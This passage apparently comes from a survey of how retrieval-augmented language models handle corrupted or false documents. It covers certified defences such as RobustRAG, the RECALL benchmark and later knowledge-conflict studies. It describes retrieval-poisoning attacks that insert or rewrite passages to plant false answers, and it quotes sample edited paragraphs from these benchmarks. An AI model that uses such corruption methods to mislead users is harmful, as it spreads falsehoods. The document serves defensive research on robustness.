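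*Don't Pick a Winner* proves that a symmetric measure of how strongly a model and a document conflict provides no evidence about which is right. A method called AdaCAD uses such a measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to compare the probabilities a model gives to the next token with and without the document. It amplifies the document's influence more when they differ more. If a model gives X 80% alone and 20% with the document, the divergence is the same as if those figures were reversed. On questions the model answered correctly alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts, compared with 20% for the same kind of model simply reading them. The paper concludes that a system needs evidence about the model's knowledge of each fact and a user-adjustable prior for the context. Its predictions about fixed rules and divergence held for thirteen methods and two underlying models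 on a benchmark called GRACE.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

Reliability, r, is hard to estimate well, and an attacker who knows how a system estimates it will try to manipulate the estimate. Certificates avoid this problem because they don't use r. A certificate is a proof that an answer cannot change if at most a stated number of documents are corrupted, whatever those documents contain.

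Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defence of this kind for RAG. They assume an attacker who can insert up to k′ passages among the k retrieved ones, write anything in them and place them in any position. The attacker also knows the model, its weights, the defence and the user's question. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic because a defence that survives a few known attacks often fails against a new one.

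Ordinary RAG puts all the passages in one prompt, so a single bad passage can affect how the model reads the rest. In RobustRAG, the model answers the question separately from each passage, or from each small group of passages, so one corrupted passage can spoil only one answer. The system then aggregates the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the aggregation is a majority vote. Suppose that of ten passages, seven lead the model to the true answer, two to the same false answer and one to an abstention. If an attacker rewrites two of the seven, the true answer still wins by 5 to 4, but if the attacker rewrites three, the false answer wins by 5 to 4. Each rewritten passage can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so k′ rewritten passages cannot change the result if the winner's lead is greater than 2k′.

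An attacker who can insert passages but not rewrite them is weaker. Inserting k′ passages can push the k′ lowest-ranked originals out of the top k (here, ten) but cannot alter the others. Xiang and colleagues therefore count the votes from the top k − k′ original passages and certify the winner if it leads by more than k′ votes. Most of their results concern insertion, but they extend the proofs to rewriting.

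### Aggregating free text

Voting works poorly for open questions because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest." Xiang and colleagues designed two alternatives.

Keyword aggregation extracts the distinct keywords and phrases from each answer, ignoring any answer that contains "I don't know". It counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a word within a passage doesn't help the attacker. The system keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold,

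μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers that didn't abstain. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The system sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically and asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone, without the passages.

Suppose an attacker inserts one of ten passages, and eight of the nine honest passages produce "Everest" while one mistakenly produces "K2". With ten answers, the threshold is 2. "Everest" always meets it, and the attacker's invented "Fuji" never can, because its count is only 1. "K2" also has a count of 1, but the attacker can raise it to 2 by repeating the mistake. Whatever the inserted passage contains, the final prompt will have either "Everest" alone or both "Everest" and "K2". The certification procedure runs the model on both prompts and certifies the question only if both replies are right. In general, it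 tries every combination of the keywords that the attacker could raise to the threshold, and stops without certifying the question if there are more than 15 such keywords.

Decoding aggregation works earlier, while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes the probability of every next token separately for each passage, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the system chooses that token. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have written with no passages, which no attacker can influence through retrieval.

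A probability lies between 0 and 1, so k′ corrupted passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most k′. Let A and B be the totals for the top two tokens over the honest passages. If A − B > η + k′, the leading token always wins. If the gap is smaller, the attacker may be able to force the system to use the no-passage token, in which case the procedure follows both branches. If the attacker may be able to make the system choose the attacker's own token, the procedure abandons certification. For short answers, η is 0. For biographies, Xiang and colleagues used values of 1 and 4, because a model can predict many words of a long text from the sentence so far, without any passage.

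### What RobustRAG can certify

A question counts towards certified accuracy only if the system's answer is right under every attack within the limit. M(r, a) is the score of a response r against the reference answer a, and a defence is τ-robust on a question if M(r, a) ≥ τ for every response the attacker could cause. For short questions, M is 1 if the response contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the average of the certified values of τ across questions.

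The researchers took 100 questions from each of several datasets and retrieved the top ten results from Google. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with one inserted passage. RealtimeQA contains questions about the news, and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google.

| Questions | Aggregation | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
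| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Keyword | 71% | 38% |
| | Decoding | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | Keyword | 61% | 26% |
| | Decoding | 62% | 29% |

Keyword aggregation did not reduce clean accuracy on RealtimeQA, where ordinary RAG scored 69% and the model without retrieval scored 8%. But the guarantee is much weaker for open questions than for multiple choice. With 100 questions per dataset, differences of a few points between the two aggregation methods are weak evidence that either is better.

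Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and actual attacks did less damage than it allows. When the researchers planted a false passage among the RealtimeQA results, ordinary RAG's accuracy fell to 16%, while the keyword version scored 72%. The worst possible attack would leave the keyword version's accuracy somewhere between 38% and 72%. Certified accuracy falls as the attacker controls more passages, reaching zero at five of the ten.

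The method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It makes ten calls to the model, but each call processes only one passage. Larger groups of passages give the model more information in each call but leave fewer independent answers. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed decoding aggregation's seven-point loss but lowered its certified accuracy.

The certification procedure starts from clean passages and a known right answer, so it can evaluate a defence on a test set, but users can't use it to check whether a particular answer to a new question is safe.

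### Using rank and contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG is wrong to discard most of the text and ignore the order of the search results. Like RobustRAG, their method has the language model answer separately from each document. A second model then checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system selects the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents, so it would choose documents 1, 2 and 3 over documents 1, 2 and 5. The language model then reads the chosen documents together, so it can still write a detailed answer.

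The difference is largest in long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the method scored 80 out of 100 on writing biographies, while RobustRAG's keyword version scored 61. On Natural Questions, the method scored 66% and RobustRAG's keyword version 60% without an attack, and 65% and 59% when an attacker controlled the lowest-ranked document. Those attacks used prompt injection, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements.

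If the contradiction detector never errs and fewer than half of the documents are corrupted, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of honest documents. For an imperfect detector, the main theorem applies when at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted. If the detector's error rates are also low enough, the probability of selecting a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With ten documents, two of them corrupted, the theorem applies only if the detector finds contradictions in fewer than one in sixteen pairs of honest answers.

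That condition is hard to meet, partly because detectors make mistakes. The one in these experiments was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, though neither figure measures exactly what the theorem requires. Honest pages also often contradict each other. The pages that gave 35, 37 and 38 as the number of countries recognising same-sex marriage were all honest, yet every correctly detected contradiction among them would count as an error under the theorem.

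The two teams also disagree about whether to trust a document's search rank. Xiang and colleagues exclude rankings and timestamps from their proofs because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues reply that search engines have spent more than two decades defending their top results, and that an attacker will find it easier to reach tenth place than first. This seems reasonable for a major search engine, but much less so for a company's document store, where rank may reflect only textual similarity to the question, which is easy to fake.

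### Certifying a position instead of an answer

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG call the model once for each passage or group. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this extra computation by aggregating the passages' embeddings before the model writes anything. In its standard setting, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 subsets of three. It joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector and measures the angle between every pair of these vectors. It then looks for the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets. The model receives a weighted average of the embeddings in that subset, with more weight on passages closer to the question.

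Let R be a radius large enough that a ball around the original centre still contains more than half of the subsets after any permitted corruption. The smallest ball that contains a majority after the attack therefore has a radius of at most R. Since both balls contain more than half of the subsets, they share at least one, so their centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre takes a lot of computation, and the approximation used in practice raises the bound to three times an estimated radius.

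Clean subsets must also form a majority. If ε of the K passages are corrupted and each subset has n passages, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With eight passages and subsets of three, one corrupted passage leaves 35 clean subsets out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20. So the guarantee covers a single corrupted passage, while a simple majority vote over the same eight could tolerate more if the honest passages agreed.

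The certificate limits how far the selected embeddings can move, but it doesn't show that the answer stays right. The limit is also loose. On Natural Questions under one attack, it averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with another small model, Vicuna-7B. Vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure.

Tan and colleagues are also inconsistent about a central assumption, that clean and corrupted passages are clearly separated. Their threat model does not require this separation, but they assume it in an appendix, where they concede that no geometric method can guarantee a clean selection without it. The two-worlds argument applies here too, because a false passage that differs from a true one by a single date may have almost the same embedding. A defence that uses only embeddings then cannot tell them apart.

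When there are many subsets, the system samples about 200 of them. The paper proves that, with high probability, the sampled radius will not exceed the true one. A safety guarantee needs the opposite bound, because an underestimated radius makes the certified limit look tighter than it is. In the paper's experiments, the sampled and full results were usually within 3% of each other.

PRA-RAG does better in practice than its certificate guarantees. With Mistral-7B and one poisoned passage in eight, it gave the attacker's answer to 1% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 9% for RobustRAG and 46% for ordinary RAG. It took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. But RobustRAG was more accurate with Mistral on all three datasets tested, while PRA-RAG was more accurate with Vicuna.

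### The conditions behind a certificate

All these guarantees depend on a limit on the number of corrupted passages, and none provides a way to verify that the limit holds. Defences applied during retrieval aim to let fewer corrupted passages reach the prompt. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) offers such defences and gives a sufficient condition for their robustness. But the limit applies to passages, and an attacker may control many passages through a single source. Someone who publishes the same false page on six sites gets six votes in a system that treats the sites as independent, although by the Bayes calculation the six pages should count as one.

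There must also be enough benign passages that contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone if malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones. They assume that neither people nor models have reliable prior knowledge of the answer, since retrieval would otherwise be unnecessary. Yet models often retrieve documents for questions they could already answer, and a vote over passages makes no use of that prior knowledge.

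Passages that no attacker planted can also be wrong, and a certificate offers no protection if most of them are. Soon after PayPal replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive, most pages about the company would still have named him in that role. A majority vote would have returned his name, and his lead in the vote would have made that answer very stable. Certified accuracy on a test set excludes such cases because researchers can check each answer against the correct one, which a user doesn't have.

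Finally, answering from isolated passages assumes that one passage is enough. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and one page names the director while another gives the director's birthplace. The model could answer from both pages together, but it should abstain when it sees only one. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that need a single passage, and suggest splitting harder ones into simple steps. Tan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a dataset written to require two documents. With Mistral-7B and no attack, it scored 57%, compared with 55% for ordinary RAG. Perhaps many of those questions can be answered from one passage. When a question does need two steps, both must be certified. If each step had a 38% chance of certification, as on RealtimeQA, and the two were independent, the guarantee would cover about 14% of such questions.

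## The RECALL benchmark

RECALL, a benchmark that Yi Liu, Lianzhe Huang and colleagues released in November 2023, tests whether one false paragraph is enough to change a model's correct answer. Unlike the two-worlds argument, which concerns a model that has no information about the question, RECALL uses facts that were presumably in the models' training data.

### How the false paragraphs were made

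The facts come from two existing datasets. EventKG describes historical events as structured records, with entries such as the start date, the end date and the people involved. UJ covers terms from computer science, mathematics and physics, and gives a one-sentence definition of each term and other sentences about it. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) did most of the writing and editing.

One of the EventKG events, for example, is the trial of Joan of Arc. ChatGPT turned its record into a paragraph stating that the trial ran from 9 January to 29 May 1431 and that Pierre Cauchon was both prosecutor and judge. It then wrote a question about who the judge was and a false answer, Jean d'Estivet. An answer edit, which the benchmark calls QA-A, replaces the true answer in the paragraph with the false one. A non-answer edit, or QA-NA, leaves Cauchon as the judge and introduces an error elsewhere, here by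 moving the trial to 1432.

The UJ edits were made differently. For answer edits, ChatGPT changed the meaning of some words in the phrase that answers the question. For non-answer edits, either ChatGPT changed words elsewhere in the paragraph, or the researchers took a sentence describing another term, replaced that term's name with the target's, and added the sentence by hand. The researchers also discarded EventKG samples in which a non-answer edit had damaged the answer. The benchmark has over 47,000 samples.

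Each question comes with two options, the true answer and ChatGPT's false one. The model chooses between them with the original paragraph, with the edited paragraph and with no paragraph. It never receives more than one paragraph at a time, or any information about the paragraph's source, so it can judge the paragraph's accuracy only from its memory and any contradictions in the text.

A second task is text generation. With EventKG, the model turns an event's record into prose, and with UJ it reads a paragraph about a term and writes a one-sentence definition.

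Liu and colleagues tested four open chat models: ChatGLM2 with 6 billion parameters, and Llama2, Vicuna and Baichuan2 with 13 billion each. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds, and the results rarely varied by more than half a percentage point.

### M-Rate and R-Rate

The benchmark's main measure is the Misleading Rate, or M-Rate. Among the questions a model answers correctly with no paragraph, the M-Rate is the share it gets wrong with the edited paragraph. QA-A has only two options, so every wrong choice is the planted answer, whereas in *ClashEval* Llama-3 sometimes gave a third answer.

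For text generation, Liu and colleagues use the Mistake Reappearance Rate, or R-Rate. On EventKG it is the share of edited words that turn up in the model's output. UJ needed an adjustment because its original and edited words don't match one to one:

R-Rate on UJ = (share of edited words that appear in the output) ÷ (share of original words that appear)

For example, if 30% of the edited words and 40% of the original words appeared, the R-Rate would be 75% (30/40). The usual scores for generated text, which measure its overlap with a reference text, hardly changed when the source contained errors. A wrong date changes only one word in a paragraph, so it barely affects these scores.

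### What one false paragraph did

On EventKG, Llama2 chose the right option 62.2% of the time with no paragraph, 96.6% with the true paragraph and 12.8% when the answer in the paragraph was edited. Random guessing would have given 50%. The table shows the results for all four models with edited text.

| Dataset | Model | QA-A accuracy | QA-A M-Rate | QA-NA accuracy | QA-NA M-Rate | R-Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
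| EventKG | ChatGLM2-6B | 15.7% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 5.4% | 85.1% |
| | Llama2-13B | 12.8% | 84.9% | 94.3% | 3.6% | 92.0% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 13.0% | 85.0% | 91.1% | 6.4% | 90.9% |
| | Baichuan2-13B | 15.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% | 9.2% | 90.5% |
| | Average | 14.2% | 83.5% | 90.8% | 6.1% | 89.6% |
| UJ | ChatGLM2-6B | 36.1% | 55.8% | 78.7% | 11.3% | 65.9% |
| | Llama2-13B | 27.5% | 68.6% | 84.1% | 10.7% | 74.1% |
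| | Vicuna-13B | 33.4% | 60.5% | 78.9% | 12.3% | 69.7% |
| | Baichuan2-13B | 36.6% | 57.2% | 71.3% | 18.0% | 55.2% |
| | Average | 33.4% | 60.5% | 78.2% | 13.1% | 66.2% |

The location of the error matters far more than the choice of model. Compared with the true paragraph, an error in the answer lowered Llama2's score on EventKG by 83.8 points, while an error elsewhere in the paragraph lowered it by only 2.3. Larger models did not do better within this narrow range of sizes, since ChatGLM2, by far the smallest, had the lowest QA-A M-Rate on both datasets.

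Answer edits misled the models much less on UJ than on EventKG. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the UJ edits are mostly logical errors, which contradict the rest of the paragraph and make the models rely on their own knowledge. An EventKG edit swaps one name or date for another, so the paragraph remains coherent. The same idea would explain why non-answer edits did more harm on UJ, where the error may contradict the true answer in the paragraph and cast doubt on it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the coherence of the edits while holding the facts constant, and the two datasets also differ in other ways.

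The R-Rates are harder to interpret. A person who asks for a record to be written up as prose usually wants the contents of the record, so a model that repeats a wrong date from it has arguably done its job. The 90% on EventKG therefore shows mainly that the models' answers were faithful to the record, as distinct from factual. The UJ task is closer to a test of knowledge, because a model could define a term such as "entropy" without reading anything. Liu and colleagues speculate that the UJ R-Rate is lower because a one-sentence definition has no room for most of the edited words. But their formula divides by the share of original words that appear, which should already correct for this.

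### How many right answers were guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get half of all two-option questions right. Liu and colleagues don't adjust for this, but a rough correction is easy to make. Let K be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and suppose that it guesses the rest without bias. For Llama2 on EventKG,

K + (1 − K)/2 = 0.622, so K = 0.244

Out of 100 questions, Llama2 would know the answers to about 24 and guess on the other 76, getting 38 right. More than half of its 62 right answers would be lucky guesses. When a false paragraph changes a lucky guess, it hasn't overridden anything the model knew. A model that knew nothing, ignored the paragraph and guessed again each time would have an M-Rate of 50%.

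However, guessing can't explain all of the damage. An M-Rate of 84.9% means that Llama2 lost about 53 of its 62 right answers. Even if those included all 38 lucky guesses, the other 15 weren't guesses. Llama2 therefore lost between about 62% and 100% of the 24 right answers that weren't guesses.

This lower bound depends on the guesses being unbiased. For EventKG, ChatGPT was told to replace the answer with an unrelated value, so some of the options may have been easy to rule out. If a model with no knowledge of the answer could pick the right option 60% of the time, K would be only 5.5%. The roughly nine right answers that Llama2 still gave after reading the false paragraphs could then include everything it knew, and there would be no lower bound.

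Guessing could also explain the gap between the datasets. Llama2 did better on UJ when given no paragraph, so fewer of its right answers there were guesses, and an edited paragraph is presumably less likely to change an answer the model knows than one it guessed. RECALL's results don't distinguish this effect from that of incoherent edits.

### How much falsehood cancels the benefit of retrieval

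The same accuracies show how many false paragraphs it would take to make retrieval useless. The paper doesn't make this calculation either. Let n be a model's accuracy with no paragraph, t its accuracy with true paragraphs and f its accuracy with false ones. If a share s of the paragraphs is false, overall accuracy is (1 − s)t + sf. Setting this equal to n gives the break-even share:

s = (t − n) ÷ (t − f)

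On EventKG, Llama2 does better with the paragraphs than without them if fewer than about 41% of them are false, calculated as (96.6 − 62.2) ÷ (96.6 − 12.8). With one false paragraph in ten, it would still score about 88%, 26 points more than it scored without any.

On UJ, Llama2's break-even share is only about 27%. The false paragraphs did less harm there, since they left its accuracy at 27.5% instead of 12.8%. But Llama2 needed the true paragraphs less, so they had less to add. Retrieval therefore tolerates less falsehood where a model knows more. In the extreme case of questions that the model always gets right alone, the break-even share is zero, because a document can only do harm. (This is the same reasoning that led Mallen and colleagues to skip retrieval for popular subjects.)

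These percentages shouldn't be applied to real systems. The two-option format inflates n through lucky guesses, which makes retrieval look less useful than it would be for someone who wants a written answer. Without those guesses, Llama2 would score about 24% alone and 93% with true paragraphs. If false paragraphs reduced its score to zero, the break-even share would be (93 − 24) ÷ 93, or about 74%. RECALL's paragraphs have the opposite effect and make retrieval look more useful, because every true paragraph contains the answer. A search engine also returns accurate pages that don't, which lowers t and the break-even share.

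The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, but a false answer that a document appears to support may well leave a user worse off than an unsupported guess.

### Telling the model to trust itself

Liu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was an instruction at the end of each question, telling the model to believe its own knowledge when the supplied text contradicted it. The second was DoLa, which picks each token by comparing the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favouring tokens whose probability has risen in between. It is based on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late in the computation. The table gives averages over the four models, again with edited text.

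| | No fix | Instruction | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventKG, QA-A M-Rate | 83.5% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| EventKG, QA-NA M-Rate | 6.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| EventKG, R-Rate | 89.6% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| UJ, QA-A M-Rate | 60.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| UJ, QA-NA M-Rate | 13.1% | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| UJ, R-Rate | 66.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |

The instruction helped a little when the answer was false (QA-A) and hurt when the answer was true but something else in the paragraph was wrong (QA-NA). ChatGLM2's results changed most on EventKG, where its M-Rate fell from 80.9% to 74.9% on QA-A and rose from 5.4% to 11.5% on QA-NA.

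The Joan of Arc question is one that the instruction led a model to get wrong. After reading the paragraph with the wrong dates, which still names Cauchon as the judge, ChatGLM2 chose Cauchon. With the instruction added, it chose Jean d'Estivet, who isn't mentioned in the paragraph. Liu and colleagues think that the instruction lowers a model's trust in the whole text, including the true parts. That fits the numbers well. If so, the models were discounting everything they had read instead of comparing individual claims with their memory, which was the purpose of the instruction.

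On EventKG, the instruction added 2.5 points of accuracy on QA-A and removed 4.2 on QA-NA, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 63% of flawed paragraphs had their error in the answer itself. Most errors will probably lie elsewhere, because only one or two of the many statements on a long web page bear on any given question. Liu and colleagues tested the fixes only on edited text, so they don't report how the instruction affects answers from wholly true paragraphs, which a real system would retrieve most of the time.

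The paper describes the benefit on QA-A as steady, which slightly overstates it, since ChatGLM2's M-Rate on UJ rose from 55.8% to 56.6%. Most of the fall in the UJ R-Rate comes from Vicuna, which went from 69.7% to 58.1%, while Baichuan2 didn't improve.

DoLa raised average accuracy slightly on every question-answering task but left the EventKG M-Rates almost unchanged, and on UJ it increased the share of errors that the models repeated. This is unsurprising because every layer DoLa compares has already processed the false paragraph, so a token's rise in probability in the later layers may come from the paragraph as easily as from the model's memory.

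### A drop in confidence

The paper's most promising result, though small, comes from an analysis of token probabilities. Liu and colleagues took the questions that ChatGLM2 answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when given edited text, and averaged the token probabilities within each answer. For text generation, they compared the probabilities of the original words with those of the edited words.

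| | EventKG, right | EventKG, wrong | UJ, right | UJ, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-A | 0.815 | 0.726 | 0.811 | 0.753 |
| QA-NA | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.805 | 0.667 |
| Text generation | 0.717 | 0.546 | 0.710 | 0.544 |

ChatGLM2 was less confident in its wrong answers in all six comparisons, and the drop was largest in text generation. So even when the model followed a false paragraph, its output probabilities partly reflected the conflict. Liu and colleagues propose that future systems could use this to steer a model towards the right answer.

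The table is far from enough to build a working detector, though. It covers one small model and only the cases in which the false text succeeded. A detector would also have to recognise when a true paragraph corrects a mistaken memory, and the paper gives no probabilities for those cases. If confidence drops there too, a rule that returns to memory after every drop would discard the corrections that make retrieval useful. The probabilities for right and wrong answers may also overlap a lot, which the averages wouldn't show, and a probability of 0.73 doesn't look suspicious on its own.

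### The same measure on newer models

RECALL's four models were small even by the standards of 2023. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on current models, and it tested 15 systems. It also edited one statement in a passage and measured the effect only on questions that each model had answered correctly closed-book. It avoided some of RECALL's weaknesses. On its three general question sets, the models write a short answer instead of choosing between two, so lucky guesses are rare. An answer counts as misled only if it matches the planted falsehood and not the truth.

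They also compared two instructions. The first tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth and follow them "even if the documents appear mistaken". The second tells it to prefer its own knowledge when a document conflicts with well-known facts. In one case, a version of Llama-3-8B answered "Tomb Raider" without documents and was given a passage edited to say "Uncharted". It switched to "Uncharted" under the first instruction and kept "Tomb Raider" under the second.

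The next table shows the share misled for five of the systems on trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the passage. Other researchers trained the Search-R1 model to run its own searches, but here it had to use the passages it was given.

| Model | Documents first | Own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
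| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

All of these figures are far below the 83.5% in RECALL, but the questions, edits and scoring differ, so the fall can't all be due to better models. Comparing models within the table is safer. Llama-3-8B was misled about twice as often as GPT-5.6 under the first instruction and three times as often under the second, although each model's rate covers a different set of questions, the ones it could already answer correctly. On multiple-choice questions from American medical exams, a format closer to RECALL's, the rates under the first instruction were 21.4% for GPT-5.6 and 41.7% for Llama-3-8B.

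The choice of instruction made a difference of about 12 points on the trivia questions, compared with 3 in RECALL. Part of the reason is that Zhou and colleagues compared self-trust with an explicit order to defer, while RECALL compared it with having no such instruction. Self-trust also seemed to do no harm. With unedited passages, the seven commercial models averaged about 90% accuracy under either instruction. In a separate check on two 8-billion-parameter models, the order to defer increased harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 points, without any clear gain on questions the models had got wrong on their own. These results are more encouraging than RECALL's, but Zhou and colleagues edited only the statement containing the answer. They did not test passages like the Joan of Arc paragraph, in which the answer is true but a neighbouring date is false, and RECALL's instruction backfired on such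 paragraphs.

Their work also gives some indication of how reliable machine-made or formulaic edits are. Six people checked 1,000 of the edited passages, and 88.1% passed every test, including that the passage supported the planted answer and did not reveal the true one. The instructions had a slightly larger effect on the edits that passed. If a similar share of RECALL's edits is faulty, its M-Rates may be a little too low, since a paragraph that fails to support the false answer is less likely to mislead.

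Results on RGB, a benchmark from the same period (September 2023) that also gives models documents with planted errors, are consistent with RECALL's. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that such documents reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 93% to 9%, and that of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 96% to 71%. These falls are net of any questions the models got right only with the documents, so the false documents must have misled GPT-3.5 on at least 90% of the questions it could answer alone, and GPT-4o-mini on at least 26%.

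Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, used RECALL's measure on four-option multiple-choice questions about 2,135 listed companies. Their false context resembles the sentences that Liu and colleagues added to UJ by hand. To mislead a model about Apple's industry, they took a summary of Johnson & Johnson and replaced the company's name with Apple's, so the text described Apple as a pharmaceutical group based in New Brunswick, New Jersey. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the other four models they tested often copied the false information. Larger models generally resisted better, though not reliably. Elsewhere the paper describes a subtler edit that changes only the value in question, so it isn't clear how obvious the falsehoods were. If they were all as obvious as the one about Apple, the text contained many signs that it was false, and subtler edits would probably have misled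 the models more often.

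## Later tests with planted falsehoods

The models tested in RECALL usually gave up a right answer after reading one false paragraph, but other experiments seem to disagree about how easily this happens. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found models repeating memorised answers that contradicted the passage they were given. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models readily accepted a false text if it was coherent and the only one they received, but favoured their memory when they received texts on both sides. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in how the texts were edited, how many documents the models received and what instructions they were given.

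### Clinging to memory or giving in

Longpre's team took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The team gave the edited passages to T5, an older Google model that they had trained on questions from either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set about news articles. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage.

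The model trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time, and the one trained on Natural Questions up to 20%, depending on the test questions. Longpre and colleagues counted the original answer as a failure because they wanted the model to answer "Taiwan". For someone who wants the truth, the problem is instead that the model trained on Natural Questions lost at least 80% of its right answers. This is close to RECALL's 83.5% on EventKG, although the baseline here is accuracy with a true passage.

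Their summary measure, the memorisation ratio, hides this loss:

memorisation ratio = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the planted one. The ratio leaves out all other answers. For example, if a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the planted one 50% and something else 30%, its memorisation ratio is 20/70, or 29%, but it has lost 80% of its right answers.

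The 75% on NewsQA shows heavy reliance on memory, which T5's training partly explains. The models repeated the original answer most often on questions they had trained on or very similar ones. A general chat model has usually had less practice giving one fixed answer to each test question.

Xie and colleagues suspected that crude edits were another cause. Replacing one name can make a text contradict itself. After reading "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", for example, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." So instead of editing existing texts, the team had ChatGPT write new ones. Each of eight models first answered a question and wrote down the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer, for example that Jeff Dean, not Demis Hassabis, was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. A separate model checked that each text supported its answer,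 and the team dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. Finally, each model read the new passage and chose between its original answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain".

The models often resisted passages with swapped names but readily accepted the newly written ones. The comparison used the same models, so the most likely reason is the quality of the text. This fits the RECALL paper's explanation for the weaker effect of its incoherent edits. However, the new passages were also more persuasive in other ways. One named Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website as evidence.

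Some of the contrary passages were true. ChatGPT answered 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrongly from memory, and the team deliberately kept such questions. For example, when a model misremembered who produced the film *The Cardinal*, the contrary passage gave the correct name, Otto Preminger. The experiment therefore measured how faithfully models followed a document, so its results don't show how often they were misled.

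When the prompt contained both texts, the models tended to keep their own answers. Xie and colleagues call this a confirmation bias, but Bayes' rule would often recommend it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in X, and it reads two independent sources of equal reliability r, one supporting X and the other Y. The odds of X to Y are then

(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × r/(1 − r) × (1 − r)/r = 4 to 1

The sources cancel out, so confidence in X stays at 80%. Keeping the answer is a mistake only if the model was already overconfident or the opposing source is better. In this experiment, the model itself had written the text supporting its remembered answer, so the text added no evidence, but the model received it as an ordinary document.

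### Real documents that correct a mistake

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the usual test. They collected questions that models answered wrongly from memory and supplied real passages containing the right answer. Asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, the model answered malaria from memory, while the passage gave cholera. The researchers used six question sets and told the models to extract the answer from the passage.

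The three main models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, but they didn't always replace them with correct ones. On average, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time and a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time.

When a model kept its mistake, the passage often mentioned the mistaken answer. For Llama2-7B, this was true of 32% to 88% of such cases, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. For example, a passage about the Super Bowl 50 halftime show named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model wrongly answered Beyoncé. To test whether the mention itself mattered, the researchers added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of mistakes that Llama2-7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%. A bare mention of the remembered answer may also partly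 explain why models favoured memory when they read both sides.

The effect of model size is less clear. Among the T5 models, which had up to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones relied more on memory. But Kortukov and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the GPT-3 family in which larger models changed their answers more readily.

They conclude that models ignoring their documents is not a significant practical problem. That is reasonable when the documents are accurate, but it is not reassuring when they are false, because a model that accepted everything it read would do very well on this test.

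### How many of the passages are false

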